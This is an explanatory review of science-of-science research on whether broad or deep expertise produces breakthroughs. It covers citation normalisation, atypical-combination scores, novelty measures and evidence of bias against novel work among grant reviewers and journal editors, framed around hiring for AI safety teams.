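# Interdisciplinary research, unusual combinations and breakthroughs: the evidence and what it implies for AI safety hiring

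## The question and how it is measured

Researchers in science of science, a field that uses large records of papers, patents and careers to study how research succeeds, have long disagreed about whether breakthroughs come from breadth or depth. This matters when hiring. Suppose a team working on AI safety can fund one post and has two good candidates. One is a specialist who has spent ten years in a single field, and the other is a generalist who has spent a few years in each of several. AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it), evaluation (testing how it behaves) and governance (the laws and institutions around it), so either candidate could plausibly be useful.

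The team's own past hires provide limited evidence, because there will be few of them and the team has no record of how the people it turned down would have done. The field of science of science has larger samples. *Science of science* (2018), a review article named after the field, defines the work as searching large-scale data for patterns in how scientists produce knowledge, some common to all of science and some specific to one discipline. Most of these data describe papers rather than the people an employer has to choose between.

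### What a citation database records

A citation database records each paper's authors, journal, year of publication and reference list. A computer can search the reference lists to find all the later papers that cite a given paper. Researchers treat a paper's references as evidence of what its authors drew on, and later citations to it as evidence of how much other people used it. Both measures are imprecise, because authors don't cite everything they read and sometimes cite work they have barely read.

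Many of the large studies rely on Web of Science, a commercial database, or on Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft has discontinued. *SciImpact* (2026) names OpenAlex as the fully open alternative. Web of Science keeps the text of each reference even where it has no entry for the work cited, whereas the raw Microsoft files give only pairs of identifiers, one for the citing paper and one for the cited. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) used the Microsoft files to build a network of 56 million journal articles. Those articles contain about 1.15 billion references, of which the network keeps 90%; the rest point to books, conference papers and other documents outside it. This loss does little harm in fields where people publish in journals, but computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so a measure built on journals alone covers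 less of what they read.

Raw citation counts also mislead. According to *Source normalized indicators of citation impact* (2012), the average paper in cell biology can collect more than ten times as many citations as the average paper in mathematics. Age matters as well. In an example from Waltman's *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), a paper from 2005 has 25 citations and a paper from 2010 has ten. The older one has had five more years to collect them, so the newer one may well have had the greater impact. The most straightforward correction, which Waltman and van Eck (2018) describe in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, is a ratio:

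normalised score = citations the paper received ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

OpenAlex's *Field-Weighted Citation Impact* counts a work's citations in the year of publication and the three years after, and divides them by the average for works of the same year, type and subfield. A score of 1 is average, and a score of 2 is twice the average. A study's citation window is the number of years over which it counts citations, and a short window favours work that people take up quickly.

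The score depends on how narrowly the analyst defines a "field". Suppose, as Waltman and van Eck do, that an analyst corrects for the fact that papers in information science attract fewer citations than papers in the life sciences. Within information science, papers on the measurement of science attract more citations than papers on libraries, so the analyst corrects for that too. Within the measurement of science, papers on citation analysis attract more than papers on co-authorship. If the analyst keeps going, each paper is compared only with papers just like it, and the score carries no information. Waltman and van Eck conclude that no stopping point is objectively right, so practice varies. Web of Science has about 250 fields, while the Leiden Ranking of universities uses about 4,000.

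This matters for studies of breadth because broad papers are the hardest to assign to a field. Suppose a paper that applies topology to the shapes of cells has 30 citations. If papers of its year average 3 citations in mathematics and 30 in cell biology (the figures are invented), it scores 10 as mathematics and 1 as cell biology. Papers in general journals such as *Nature* and *Science* are also hard to place. Web of Science files these journals under "Multidisciplinary Sciences", which Waltman and van Eck point out is not a field, so analysts commonly classify their papers one at a time. A finding that interdisciplinary papers do well or badly may therefore depend partly on how those papers were classified.

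### Recombination and the burden of knowledge

The theoretical case for breadth starts from the claim that new ideas are old ideas in new combinations. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation this way in the 1930s. The economist Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) turned the claim into a mathematical model of economic growth, in which researchers produce new ideas by combining existing ones, much as an agricultural station produces new plants by crossing the varieties it already has.

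The model depends on how quickly the number of pairs grows as ideas are added. A stock of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the site New Things Under the Sun, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. Most pairs are useless (the essay's example is chicken ice cream), but if 1% of them work, the first round of testing adds 49 ideas. The stock of 149 then yields 6,076 untried pairs, which add 61 more ideas. Growth is slow for a few rounds, but by the sixth there are 153 million new pairs to test. At a million dollars a test, the entire output of the American economy in 2020 could pay for about 21 million of them.

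From that point on, the supply of possible ideas hardly matters. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit to growth is the capacity to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones. He gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for a light-bulb filament and found it easier to think of them than to test them.

Weitzman wrote about whole economies, so applying his argument to hiring takes a further step. If two researchers each know 20 ideas, each can form 190 pairs. The narrow researcher's pairs all lie within one field, while the broad researcher, with ten ideas from each of two fields, has 90 pairs within the fields and 100 across them. Breadth therefore changes the kind of combinations available but not their number. The cross-field pairs are worth having if fewer people have tried them and they are not much likelier to fail. The limit that Weitzman identifies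 may favour the specialist, who is perhaps better at telling a promising combination from a hopeless one and at making it work. Recombination theory gives a reason to expect breadth to help, but it does not show how much breadth one person should have.

The theoretical case for depth is the burden of knowledge, which the economist Benjamin Jones developed in a 2009 paper. *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (Jones, 2010) explains it with Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. One first has to climb up their backs, and the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates. In 2006 journals published 941,000 articles, which cited about 4.4 million different earlier ones. The number of articles published grew by 5.5% a year on average, doubling every 13 years. If a person can absorb only a fixed number of articles, the share they know halves every 13 years at that rate.

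People can respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower field. Jones calls the narrowing a "death of the Renaissance man" effect. He says it leaves specialists less able to borrow from other fields or carry out an idea alone, and he expects them to compensate by working in teams.

A count of articles is a crude measure of what a newcomer has to know, since many articles repeat or replace one another and textbooks condense the rest. Jones acknowledges that a scientific revolution may temporarily reduce the training a field requires, and gives the arrival of quantum mechanics in physics as an example. The burden of training depends on the field and the state it is in.

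The two theories are compatible. Jones explains why different people tend to hold the pieces of a good combination, but he doesn't imply that combining them is a waste of time. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) discusses explanations for the scarcity of breakthroughs that assume breakthroughs come from recombination. One of these is growing specialisation, because people with narrow knowledge search too small a space. The practical disagreement is about the time needed to combine fields. Learning a second field takes years that could have been spent on the first. Two specialists working together might reach the same combination sooner, or they might fail to understand each other and never reach it.

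### Three places where breadth can sit

Researchers can measure the breadth of a paper's sources, of a team or of one person. For a paper, they look at the reference list, for instance at which fields it covers or how rarely its journals are cited together (an atypicality score). For a team, they look at the members' backgrounds, and for a person, at the career.

Suppose an ecologist and a statistician, each of whom has worked only in their own field, write a paper together on fish stocks. The reference list and the team both cover two fields, but neither author does. Now suppose someone who trained as a physicist before moving to ecology writes a paper alone and cites only ecology journals. A study of reference lists would count this second paper as narrow, even though its author has a background in two fields.

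An employer cannot conclude from the success of papers with broad sources that people with broad knowledge do well. That conclusion also requires that broad people write such papers more often than narrow people do, or write better ones than a pair of specialists would. This assumption is easy to overlook because databases hold a reference list for almost every paper, whereas researchers have to infer what a person knows from earlier publications or jobs. Hiring a specialist can also broaden a team, depending on who is already on it. For example, a candidate who has worked only in international law would broaden a team whose members all come from machine learning.

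### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

The other half of the question is what breadth is supposed to produce. Ke and colleagues distinguish novelty, which is fixed when a paper is written, from impact, which depends on how other scientists receive it. An unusual set of sources indicates novelty but is not evidence of success. Studies measure success in one of three ways.

The most common measure of a breakthrough is being highly cited. Many studies count hit papers, which are those in the top 5% by citations within a comparison group, such as papers from the same field and year. But citations measure use, and researchers use papers for many reasons. Marion Bradford's 1976 method for measuring the amount of protein in a sample is still among the most cited papers in molecular biology. Li and colleagues attribute this both to its usefulness and to nothing having displaced it. Citations can also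 stop when an idea becomes such common knowledge that nobody bothers to cite its origin, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation".

A stricter test is whether a work displaces earlier work. Li and colleagues say this happens when a new idea does the same job better than a dominant one, so researchers abandon the old idea. The usual measure of displacement is the disruption index, which depends on whether later papers cite a work without also citing the sources it built on. Displacement can differ from popularity. A paper that extends an accepted theory to a dozen new subjects may gather thousands of citations without displacing the theory, while one that replaces a standard technique in a small specialty may gather fifty.

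The remaining measure is expert judgement, which researchers collect from prizes, interviews with scientists or lists such as the landmark papers that *Nature* chose for its 150th anniversary. It comes closest to what most people mean by a breakthrough, and experts can recognise work that a measure of unusual sources would miss. For example, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundations of the modern computer, has seven references. Li and colleagues found that these were to logicians and mathematics textbooks that any young logician of the time would have cited.

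But experts can name only a limited number of breakthroughs, and they usually do so long afterwards, when the outcome is known. Benjamin Jones adds that the major prizes still honour individuals, although much of the important work now comes from teams. His argument about specialisation also applies to the judges. As fields grow, each evaluator's expertise narrows, and it becomes harder to find anyone who can properly assess work that spans several fields.

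## Papers that combine familiar and unusual sources

If new ideas are old ideas in new combinations, papers that draw on unusual combinations of sources should have more influence than papers that draw on ordinary ones. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) tested this on all 17.9 million research articles in Web of Science from 1950 to 2000. Benjamin Jones, who developed the burden-of-knowledge theory, was one of its four authors. They had some reason to doubt that unusual combinations would be enough, because readers find unfamiliar ideas hard to absorb and scientists often present new work in familiar terms. Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had helped him to reach them. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds.

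### How the score works

The method treats each journal as a stand-in for an area of knowledge. For each paper, the analyst lists every pair of references and the two journals they come from. The supplement to *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* works through a 1980 chemistry paper on the synthesis of compounds found in cannabis. That paper cites 11 others, which make 55 pairs, and six of those pairs join the journals *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*. The analyst then adds up the pairs from all papers published that year, in which *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* appeared together 454 times.

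Whether 454 is a large number depends on how often researchers cite the two journals at all. To estimate what chance would produce, Uzzi and colleagues made ten scrambled copies of the whole citation network, each with 302 million citations. A computer repeatedly took two citations and swapped the papers they pointed to, provided that the two citing papers came from the same year and the two cited papers did too. Every paper kept the same number of references, the same mix of old and recent ones, and the same number of later citations, but its references no longer had anything to do with its subject. The average count for a journal pair across the ten copies is its expected count, and the variation between copies gives the standard deviation:

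z = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation

*Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* appeared together 454 times, compared with 256 times in the average scrambled copy. That gives a z score of 21.55, so the pair is conventional. *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* have a z score of −17.67, so that pair is atypical. Raw counts would be misleading here. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* appeared together 469 times, slightly more often than *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*, but they are cited so often that they would have appeared together 3,147 times by chance.

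Each paper now has a list of z scores, one for each pair of references, and two numbers summarise the list. The first is the median, which describes the paper's typical pair. A paper has high median conventionality if its median is in the upper half of all papers. The second is the 10th percentile, which describes the paper's more unusual pairs. A paper has high tail novelty if its 10th percentile is below zero. A paper can have both, because about six atypical pairs out of 55 are enough for high tail novelty, whatever the other 49 look like.

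Most papers draw mainly on familiar combinations of sources. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median z score above 99.5, and fewer than 3% had one below zero. About 41% had high tail novelty.

### How often each kind of paper succeeds

Uzzi and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if its citations in its first eight years put it in the top 5% of the whole database. The share of papers published from 1990 to 2000 that became hits was as follows.

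| | High tail novelty | Low tail novelty |
|---|---|---|
| High median conventionality | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Low median conventionality | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers with both features became hits at nearly twice the background rate of 5%. The pattern also appeared in earlier decades and with hits defined as the top 1% or the top 10%. Replacing the 10th-percentile cut-off with any other from the 1st to the 20th gave a similar result. Hit rates rose with conventionality up to somewhere between the 85th and 95th percentile, then fell.

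Even in the best group, more than 90% of papers were not hits. The table shows no sign that combining familiar and unusual sources brings a benefit beyond that associated with each feature separately. Compared with papers that have neither feature, the hit rate was 3.77 percentage points higher for papers with conventionality alone and 3.28 points higher for those with tail novelty alone. For papers with both, it was 7.06 points higher, almost exactly the sum of the two. The figures also don't show that adding an unusual reference to a paper would bring it more citations, since able researchers may both read more widely and write papers that are cited more.

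The study also compared papers by number of authors. High tail novelty appeared in about 36% of single-author papers, 40% of those with two authors and 50% of those with three or more, while median conventionality did not differ significantly. Uzzi and colleagues suggest that teams help meet the burden of knowledge because they keep their depth in a field while adding unusual combinations. This is plausible, but the study counted team members without measuring what each one knew. Three specialists with the same training count the same as three people from different fields, so the result doesn't show that mixed backgrounds produced the unusual pairs.

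A combination of sources is atypical only if researchers seldom make it, so an interdisciplinary combination need not be atypical. Uzzi and colleagues found that pairs of journals from the same Web of Science subject had higher z scores than pairs from different subjects. Yet in the 1990s only 40.1% of the pairs that crossed subjects were atypical. The rest appeared together at least as often as chance would predict. Many subjects have close neighbours. Biochemists, for example, routinely cite journals of cell biology.

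### Unusual for science or unusual for a field

The z score depends on what counts as chance. The scrambling ignores subject, so it can replace a reference to quantum physics with one to entomology. Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Co-citations in context*, measured how far this departs from what scientists do. Their set of applied physics papers from 1985 contained one reference classed as genetics and heredity. After a single shuffle against the whole of Web of Science, it contained 1,496. About 80% of the references in physical science papers go to the physical sciences, compared with the roughly 35% expected under scrambling.

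Because the baseline mixes disciplines so much, almost any two journals from the same discipline will appear together far more often than chance predicts. This probably helps explain why median z scores are so high. A paper may have high median conventionality largely because it takes most of its sources from its own discipline.

Boyack and Klavans raised a related concern in a 2014 follow-up study, which Bradley and colleagues summarise. They used a smaller set of papers from Scopus, another citation database, and replaced the scrambled networks with a simpler statistical calculation. They also found that papers with both features were more likely to be highly cited, but the discipline and the journals involved had strong effects. Papers with both features had the highest hit rate in only 64.4% of the 243 fields in the original study, though that is well above the roughly 25% expected if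 the four groups were equally likely to come first.

Boyack and Klavans also found that three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can happen by applying the method to a 1995 geography paper on tropical cyclones over the South China Sea. One of the paper's journal pairs is *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review*. The *Nature* article is about the formation of cyclones in the western Pacific, and one of the two *Monthly Weather Review* articles is about cyclones in the north-west Pacific. The pair nevertheless has a z score of −24.55, which suggests a very unusual combination. The score is so low because *Nature* publishes work from every science and most papers that cite it have nothing to do with weather.

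The method could use only ten of the geography paper's 22 references, because it leaves out books and anything else the database doesn't index. The z score also exaggerates differences between journals that attract many citations. *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* appeared together 2,226 times, 59% of the expected 3,779. *Geographical Analysis* and *Monthly Weather Review* appeared together twice, about a third of the expected 6.2, but their z score of −1.44 is much closer to zero than the first pair's because the counts are small. Many later studies use a version by Lee, Walsh and Wang (2015), which avoids this problem by dividing the observed count by the expected one.

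Bradley and colleagues tried a different remedy. For papers from 1985, 1995 and 2005 in immunology, metabolism and applied physics, they shuffled references only within each field's own literature. The general pattern disappeared. In immunology and metabolism, high conventionality still went with high citation, but tail novelty did not. In applied physics, tail novelty went with high citation, but high conventionality did not. The results also changed with the thresholds for a hit and for novelty.

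Three fields are too few to show what happens elsewhere, and both baselines are defensible. Shuffling across all of science identifies combinations that are rare in science as a whole, while shuffling within a field identifies those that are rare among people who work on the same subject. The within-field baseline is more relevant to an employer in one field, but the evidence for a general rule is weaker when it is used.

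The original study partly addressed this criticism in advance. It included a field-by-field analysis and regressions that allow for differences between fields, in which papers with high tail novelty still did better. When Mukherjee and colleagues restated the study in 2017, they kept the shuffle across all of science and again described the pattern as "nearly universal". The 64.4% figure suggests that this is too strong. The pattern describes science fairly well on average, but it can't be relied on to hold in any one field.

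### Whether the score measures novelty

A score can predict citations without measuring novelty. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) checks for this by comparing scores with expert assessments of 23,206 biomedical papers from F1000Prime, a service in which experts recommend important papers and tag them with labels such as "new finding" or "confirmation". If the score measures novelty, papers with high scores should have more tags like "new finding" and fewer like "confirmation".

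The version by Lee, Walsh and Wang passed this test. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher received 7% more "new finding" tags, 29% more "technical advance" tags, 59% more "novel drug target" tags and 13% fewer "confirmation" tags. A rival score by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), which counts journal pairs that no earlier paper had cited together, did badly. Papers that scored higher on it received slightly fewer "new finding" tags.

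These are differences between averages, and the score was little use for predicting an individual paper's tags. Bornmann and colleagues report pseudo R-squared, which indicates how much a model improves on guessing from the overall average. It was 0.33% for "new finding" and below 3% for every tag, even though the model also took account of publication year. The sample was also selective, since experts had already picked out every paper in it as worth reading. The test shows that the score can sort recommended papers slightly, but it did not measure how the score would perform on ordinary ones.

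Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) reached a more negative conclusion in *New and atypical combinations*. They studied 230,854 articles from the journals of the American Physical Society, using 846 detailed subject codes from an American Institute of Physics classification instead of journals. The atypicality score had a 91.2% correlation with disparity, a standard measure of how far apart the fields in a reference list are. The correlation was just as high after they scrambled the citations, which suggests that it comes from how the two measures are built and not from anything about physics.

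This is compatible with the finding that most interdisciplinary pairs are not atypical. Uzzi and colleagues looked at whether a pair crosses a boundary between subjects, and papers often cite across many of those boundaries. Disparity measures the distance between fields, based on how often papers cite them together, and the atypicality score uses the same information. A paper can therefore be interdisciplinary without being atypical. But a paper with a high atypicality score will nearly always draw on distant fields, so a hit rate for tail novelty is partly a hit rate for distance between fields.

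Fontana and colleagues also looked at 61 physics papers that experts had singled out, either because they led to a Nobel Prize or because the society had named them as milestones. These papers had an average atypicality score of 0.62, the same as for all the articles in the sample. Sixteen were in the top 20% for their year, compared with about 12 expected by chance. None was in the top 1%, but this means little because fewer than one would be expected there by chance. The papers on giant magnetoresistance, an effect that made smaller hard disks possible and won the 2007 prize, did not stand out on this score. Neither did the methods for cooling atoms with lasers that won the 1997 prize, which drew on a narrow range of fields.

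The Nobel test has its own limits. Prize committees reward importance as well as novelty, and the data include only citations between the society's own journals, so they would not show that a physicist had borrowed from biology. But the test is hard to dismiss, because most people would call these papers breakthroughs and the score does not distinguish them from the rest.

Fontana and colleagues explain the failure with an analogy from chemistry. Diamond and graphite are both made of carbon but differ in how the atoms bond. A reference list shows what a researcher combined but not how, so it doesn't show when familiar pieces are put together in a new way. Fontana and colleagues recommend looking for novelty in the paper itself.

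A paper's reference list may not record where its idea came from. In *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2018) asked researchers who had written landmark papers on the measurement of science how they had arrived at their ideas. The researchers traced them to practical problems, conversations with colleagues and exchanges with people in other disciplines, while the cited literature served mainly to place the idea in its field. These were a few case studies from one field, and people's memories of their own discoveries can be unreliable. Still, if their answers are typical, studies of reference lists will miss much of what a person with broad knowledge contributes, because conversations are seldom cited.

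### Newer measures

Researchers still use the 2013 method, as Ke and colleagues did in 2025 on their network of journal articles. But there are now many alternatives, which Zhao and Zhang (2025) surveyed in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*. Some of them still use references. Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, used a neural network to place journals on a kind of map, where journals that are often cited together are close to one another and atypical combinations are far apart. The map changes over time. Mark Granovetter's 1973 paper on social networks, "The Strength of Weak Ties", cited both the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics* and the *American Sociological Review*. That combination was much more unusual then than it is now, partly because the paper was so successful. An analyst who judged old papers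 by today's map would underestimate the novelty of those that changed it.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Novelty Measurement Indicator of Academic Papers*, propose a novelty measure that doesn't use journals. They count how many of a paper's references cite one another. A paper scores 0 if all of them do, which means it builds on a tightly connected literature, and 1 if none do. They scored about 20,000 papers in three groups. Roughly 57% of uncited papers scored above the overall average, compared with 52% of papers in the top 1% by citations and 35% of papers from *Science* and *Nature*.

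Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that readers are slow to recognise very novel work. Some of the uncited papers may be very novel, but a list of unrelated references can also be a sign of a poor paper. The groups also differ in subject. Social science papers score higher than others, and they make up 43% of the uncited group but only 4% of the *Science* and *Nature* group. After allowing for field, year and the number of references, Liang and colleagues found no clear relationship between citations and the score. Larger teams scored very slightly lower, whereas Uzzi and colleagues found that larger teams had more tail novelty, so the link between team size and unusual sources depends on how unusualness is measured.

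Other recent measures use a paper's text, as Fontana and colleagues recommended. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) argues that journals are too coarse to capture what a paper draws on, so it measures the distances between smaller units of knowledge in the paper's content. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) uses language models to process the full text, and gives separate scores for a paper's theory, its method, and its question and conclusion. A paper that applies a standard method to a new question could then count as novel in one respect and ordinary in another, whereas a measure based on its reference list would give it a single score.

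*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence. It combines Lee, Walsh and Wang's version of the atypicality score with a measure based on noun phrases in titles and abstracts. The second measure counts a paper as novel if it introduces a phrase that no earlier paper had used and at least one later paper uses. Requiring later use filters out misspellings and terms that no one else adopted. But it also means that researchers can't apply the measure as soon as a paper appears, and that a new idea doesn't count as new if everyone ignores it.

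## How novel papers are received

A new idea that researchers ignore at first may still be influential ten years later. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) followed papers from 2001 for 15 years to see how soon other researchers took up the novel ones and which fields those researchers worked in.

### Journal pairs that no one had cited before

The atypicality score measures how rare a pair of journals is. Wang and colleagues instead look for pairs that no paper since 1980 had cited together. Some of these pairs are easy to make because the two journals serve neighbouring specialities, so they give more weight to pairs of dissimilar journals. To compare two journals, they count how often papers from the previous three years cited each one alongside every other journal. Similarity runs from 0, if the two have no co-cited journals in common, to 1, if they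 have the same co-cited journals in the same proportions.

novelty of a paper = sum of (1 − similarity) over all its first-time pairs

One paper in the sample showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. It cites 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. One new pair was *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. The two journals had a similarity of 0.12, so the pair added 0.88 to the paper's novelty score. The total score was 6.89, in the top 1% of its field. The paper was also in the top 1% by citations and led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

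The measure leaves out the least-cited half of journals and counts a new pair only if another paper uses it within three years. The second rule could favour influential papers, because papers that build on them may reuse the pair, but the results held without it.

The sample contained 661,643 articles from every field in Web of Science. Only 11% had a new pair of journals, and just over half of those had only one. High tail novelty is much more common than a new pair. Wang and colleagues call a paper highly novel if its score is in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it has at least one new pair but a lower score. About 96% of the new pairs joined journals from different subjects, but fewer than 8% of all cross-subject pairs were new, so most interdisciplinary combinations are not novel by this measure.

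In the results below, a "novel" paper is one whose references combine journals for the first time. Such a paper may or may not contain new ideas, and this score did badly when Bornmann and colleagues tested it against expert tags.

### Slow recognition from distant fields

Over 15 years, 3.14% of highly novel papers reached the top 1% by citations for their field and year, compared with 1.48% of moderately novel papers and 0.90% of the rest. Longer reference lists probably explain much of this gap, because papers with more references have more chances to include a new pair and also attract more citations.

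Wang and colleagues therefore controlled for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration. Highly novel papers then had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1% than papers with no new pair. For an outcome this rare, odds are almost the same as probability, so a 57% increase would raise a 0.9% chance to about 1.4%.

The advantage took years to appear. The regressions imply the following odds of reaching the top 1%, relative to comparable papers with no new pair.

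| Citation window | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% lower | 27% lower |
| 2 years | 19% lower | 25% lower |
| 3 years | 10% lower | no clear difference |
| 4 years | 7% lower | 15% higher |
| 8 years | no clear difference | 32% higher |
| 15 years | 13% higher | 57% higher |

Novelty appears to hurt a paper's chances if these papers are judged after two years, but to help if they are judged after 15. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem when assessing junior researchers, whose papers have not had time to collect citations.

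Novel papers' long-run success came mostly from citations outside their own field. Wang and colleagues counted a citation as outside the field if the citing paper shared no subject category with the cited paper. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being in the top 1% by outside citations, but no clear advantage in citations from their own field. Moderately novel papers had 37% higher odds by outside citations and about 10% lower odds by citations from their own field. Among papers with the same number of citations, highly novel ones were cited by 19% more fields.

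Wang and colleagues think resistance within a novel paper's own field may partly explain the outside citations. In their own fields, highly novel papers were less likely to reach the top 1% for roughly the first seven years, after which the disadvantage disappeared. But the outside citations can be explained without resistance. A paper that draws on psychiatry and genetics is relevant to readers in both, and researchers generally take longer to notice work from another field.

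Novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals, as measured by Impact Factor, the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in the current year. After the same adjustments, the journals' Impact Factors were about 10% lower for moderately novel papers and 17% lower for highly novel ones. Because only early citations count towards the Impact Factor, an editor who wants to raise it has a reason to reject work that readers will be slow to cite. But the data cover only published papers, so they can't show whether editors rejected novel work, reviewers disliked it or authors sent it elsewhere. Novel papers were slow to gain citations even when they appeared in leading journals.

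These findings held in the life sciences, the physical sciences and engineering. Several did not hold in the arts and humanities, where Web of Science covers much less of the literature.

In 2025 Ke and colleagues reproduced the link between atypical combinations of sources and impact in almost 38 million papers. They followed the 2013 procedure closely, so the objections to its baseline also apply to their result.

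### Lower averages and more extreme successes

Highly novel papers were also riskier. Their citations varied more (the statistical model's measure of spread was 18% higher). They had 18% higher odds of being in the top 10% of their field by citations, as opposed to the middle 80%, and 15% higher odds of being in the bottom 10%. Moderately novel papers were more likely than others to be in the top 10% but no more likely to be in the bottom 10%.

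*Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001), by Lee Fleming, found a similar spread among patents. Fleming treated the technology subclasses assigned to a patent as its components, and measured a combination's familiarity by how often earlier patents had used it, adjusting for time. According to Wang and colleagues, he found that patents with unfamiliar combinations had fewer citations on average, but their citation counts varied more.

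A group with a lower average can still supply more of the extreme successes. Suppose that inventions based on familiar combinations have an average value of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and those based on new combinations have an average of 9 with a standard deviation of 4. Suppose also that both sets of values follow a bell curve. The share of each group that clears a given bar depends on how far away the bar is, measured in that group's own standard deviations:

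distance to the bar = (bar − average) ÷ standard deviation

About 40 in 1,000 new combinations clear a bar of 16, compared with about 1 in 1,000 familiar ones, because 16 is only 1.75 standard deviations above the average for new combinations but three standard deviations above the average for familiar ones. With a bar of 10, familiar combinations do better, since half of them clear it and only 40% of new ones do. New combinations also produce more failures. About 106 in 1,000 have a value below 4, compared with about 1 in 1,000 familiar ones.

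Whether novel work is worth backing therefore depends on how valuable a result must be to count as a success and how many projects someone can back. A funder with hundreds of grants can absorb the failures and wait for the few large successes. In this example, a funder with one grant who chooses a new combination is more likely to get a value below 4 than one above 16.

Novelty may not lower average citations for papers in the same way. After adjustment, highly novel papers in the 2001 sample had about 16% more citations than papers with no new pair. Wang and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) found that biochemistry papers which introduced new chemicals or new links between chemicals had more citations on average, and that their citation counts varied more. Azoulay and colleagues (2012) found fewer citations for papers with unusual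 pairs of medical index terms. Databases of published papers also leave out projects that failed before anyone wrote them up. If these failures are more common among novel projects, the average for published papers will overstate how well novel projects do.

### Grant reviewers

Evaluators judge projects before the work is done, so they can stop novel work from happening at all. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how evaluators respond to novelty with a field experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition sought research ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and attracted 150 proposals, each by a single author and averaging about six pages. The reviewers were 142 of the school's own researchers, some of whom worked on the disease and some of whom had no connection with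 it. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them.

A librarian labelled every proposal with terms from the standard index of medical research. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what share of each proposal's pairs of terms had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and ranked the proposals by that share. After statistical adjustment, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, a difference of about one standard deviation. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop. Among proposals with little novelty, slightly more novel ones tended to score higher.

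That is a large penalty, but the evidence for it is weaker than a fully randomised experiment would provide. Reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, but the proposals' novelty could not be randomised. The estimate also uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the adjustments required details available only for applicants from the host university. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 49 proposals. The simple correlation between novelty and score was close to zero (−0.03), and the penalty appears only after adjusting for each proposal's topic, its author's record and features such as its number of figures. Adding more controls increased the estimate to 3.10 points, but 49 proposals are few for so many adjustments.

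In the randomised part of the experiment, which gave a firmer result, reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Boudreau and colleagues suggest this is because experts notice more of a proposal's flaws. They found no sign that novelty affected close experts' scores differently, which counts against the idea that specialists were protecting their field from newcomers.

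Even if the novelty penalty is real, it need not be a mistake. Boudreau and colleagues accept that novel proposals may have a lower expected value, as the novel patents in Fleming's study did. A reviewer asked to score likely impact would then be right to mark them down. But a funder interested mainly in rare successes would choose projects poorly by relying on those scores, since an average score doesn't show the chance of a very good outcome. The reviewers also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so the funder could not have spotted the risk or the potential from the spread of their scores.

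### Journal editors

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found the opposite pattern at 49 journals. They studied 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physical science journals. They ranked manuscripts by the score that defines tail novelty. The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts overall. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, after allowing for other manuscript characteristics.

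Conventionality mattered more, with journals accepting the most conventional fifth of manuscripts 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth. *Cell* was an exception and favoured less conventional work. Otherwise, the pattern resembles the one that Uzzi and colleagues found in citations. Manuscripts that cited a broader range of journals, relative to the length of their reference lists, were accepted less often.

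Much of the preference for novelty came from editors, who sent the most novel fifth of papers out for review 5.6 percentage points more often. Reviewers' recommendations were not strongly related to novelty across the whole sample, though reviewers for the physical science journals somewhat favoured it. Among papers whose reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 percentage points more often, and at *Cell* the difference was 18.1 points.

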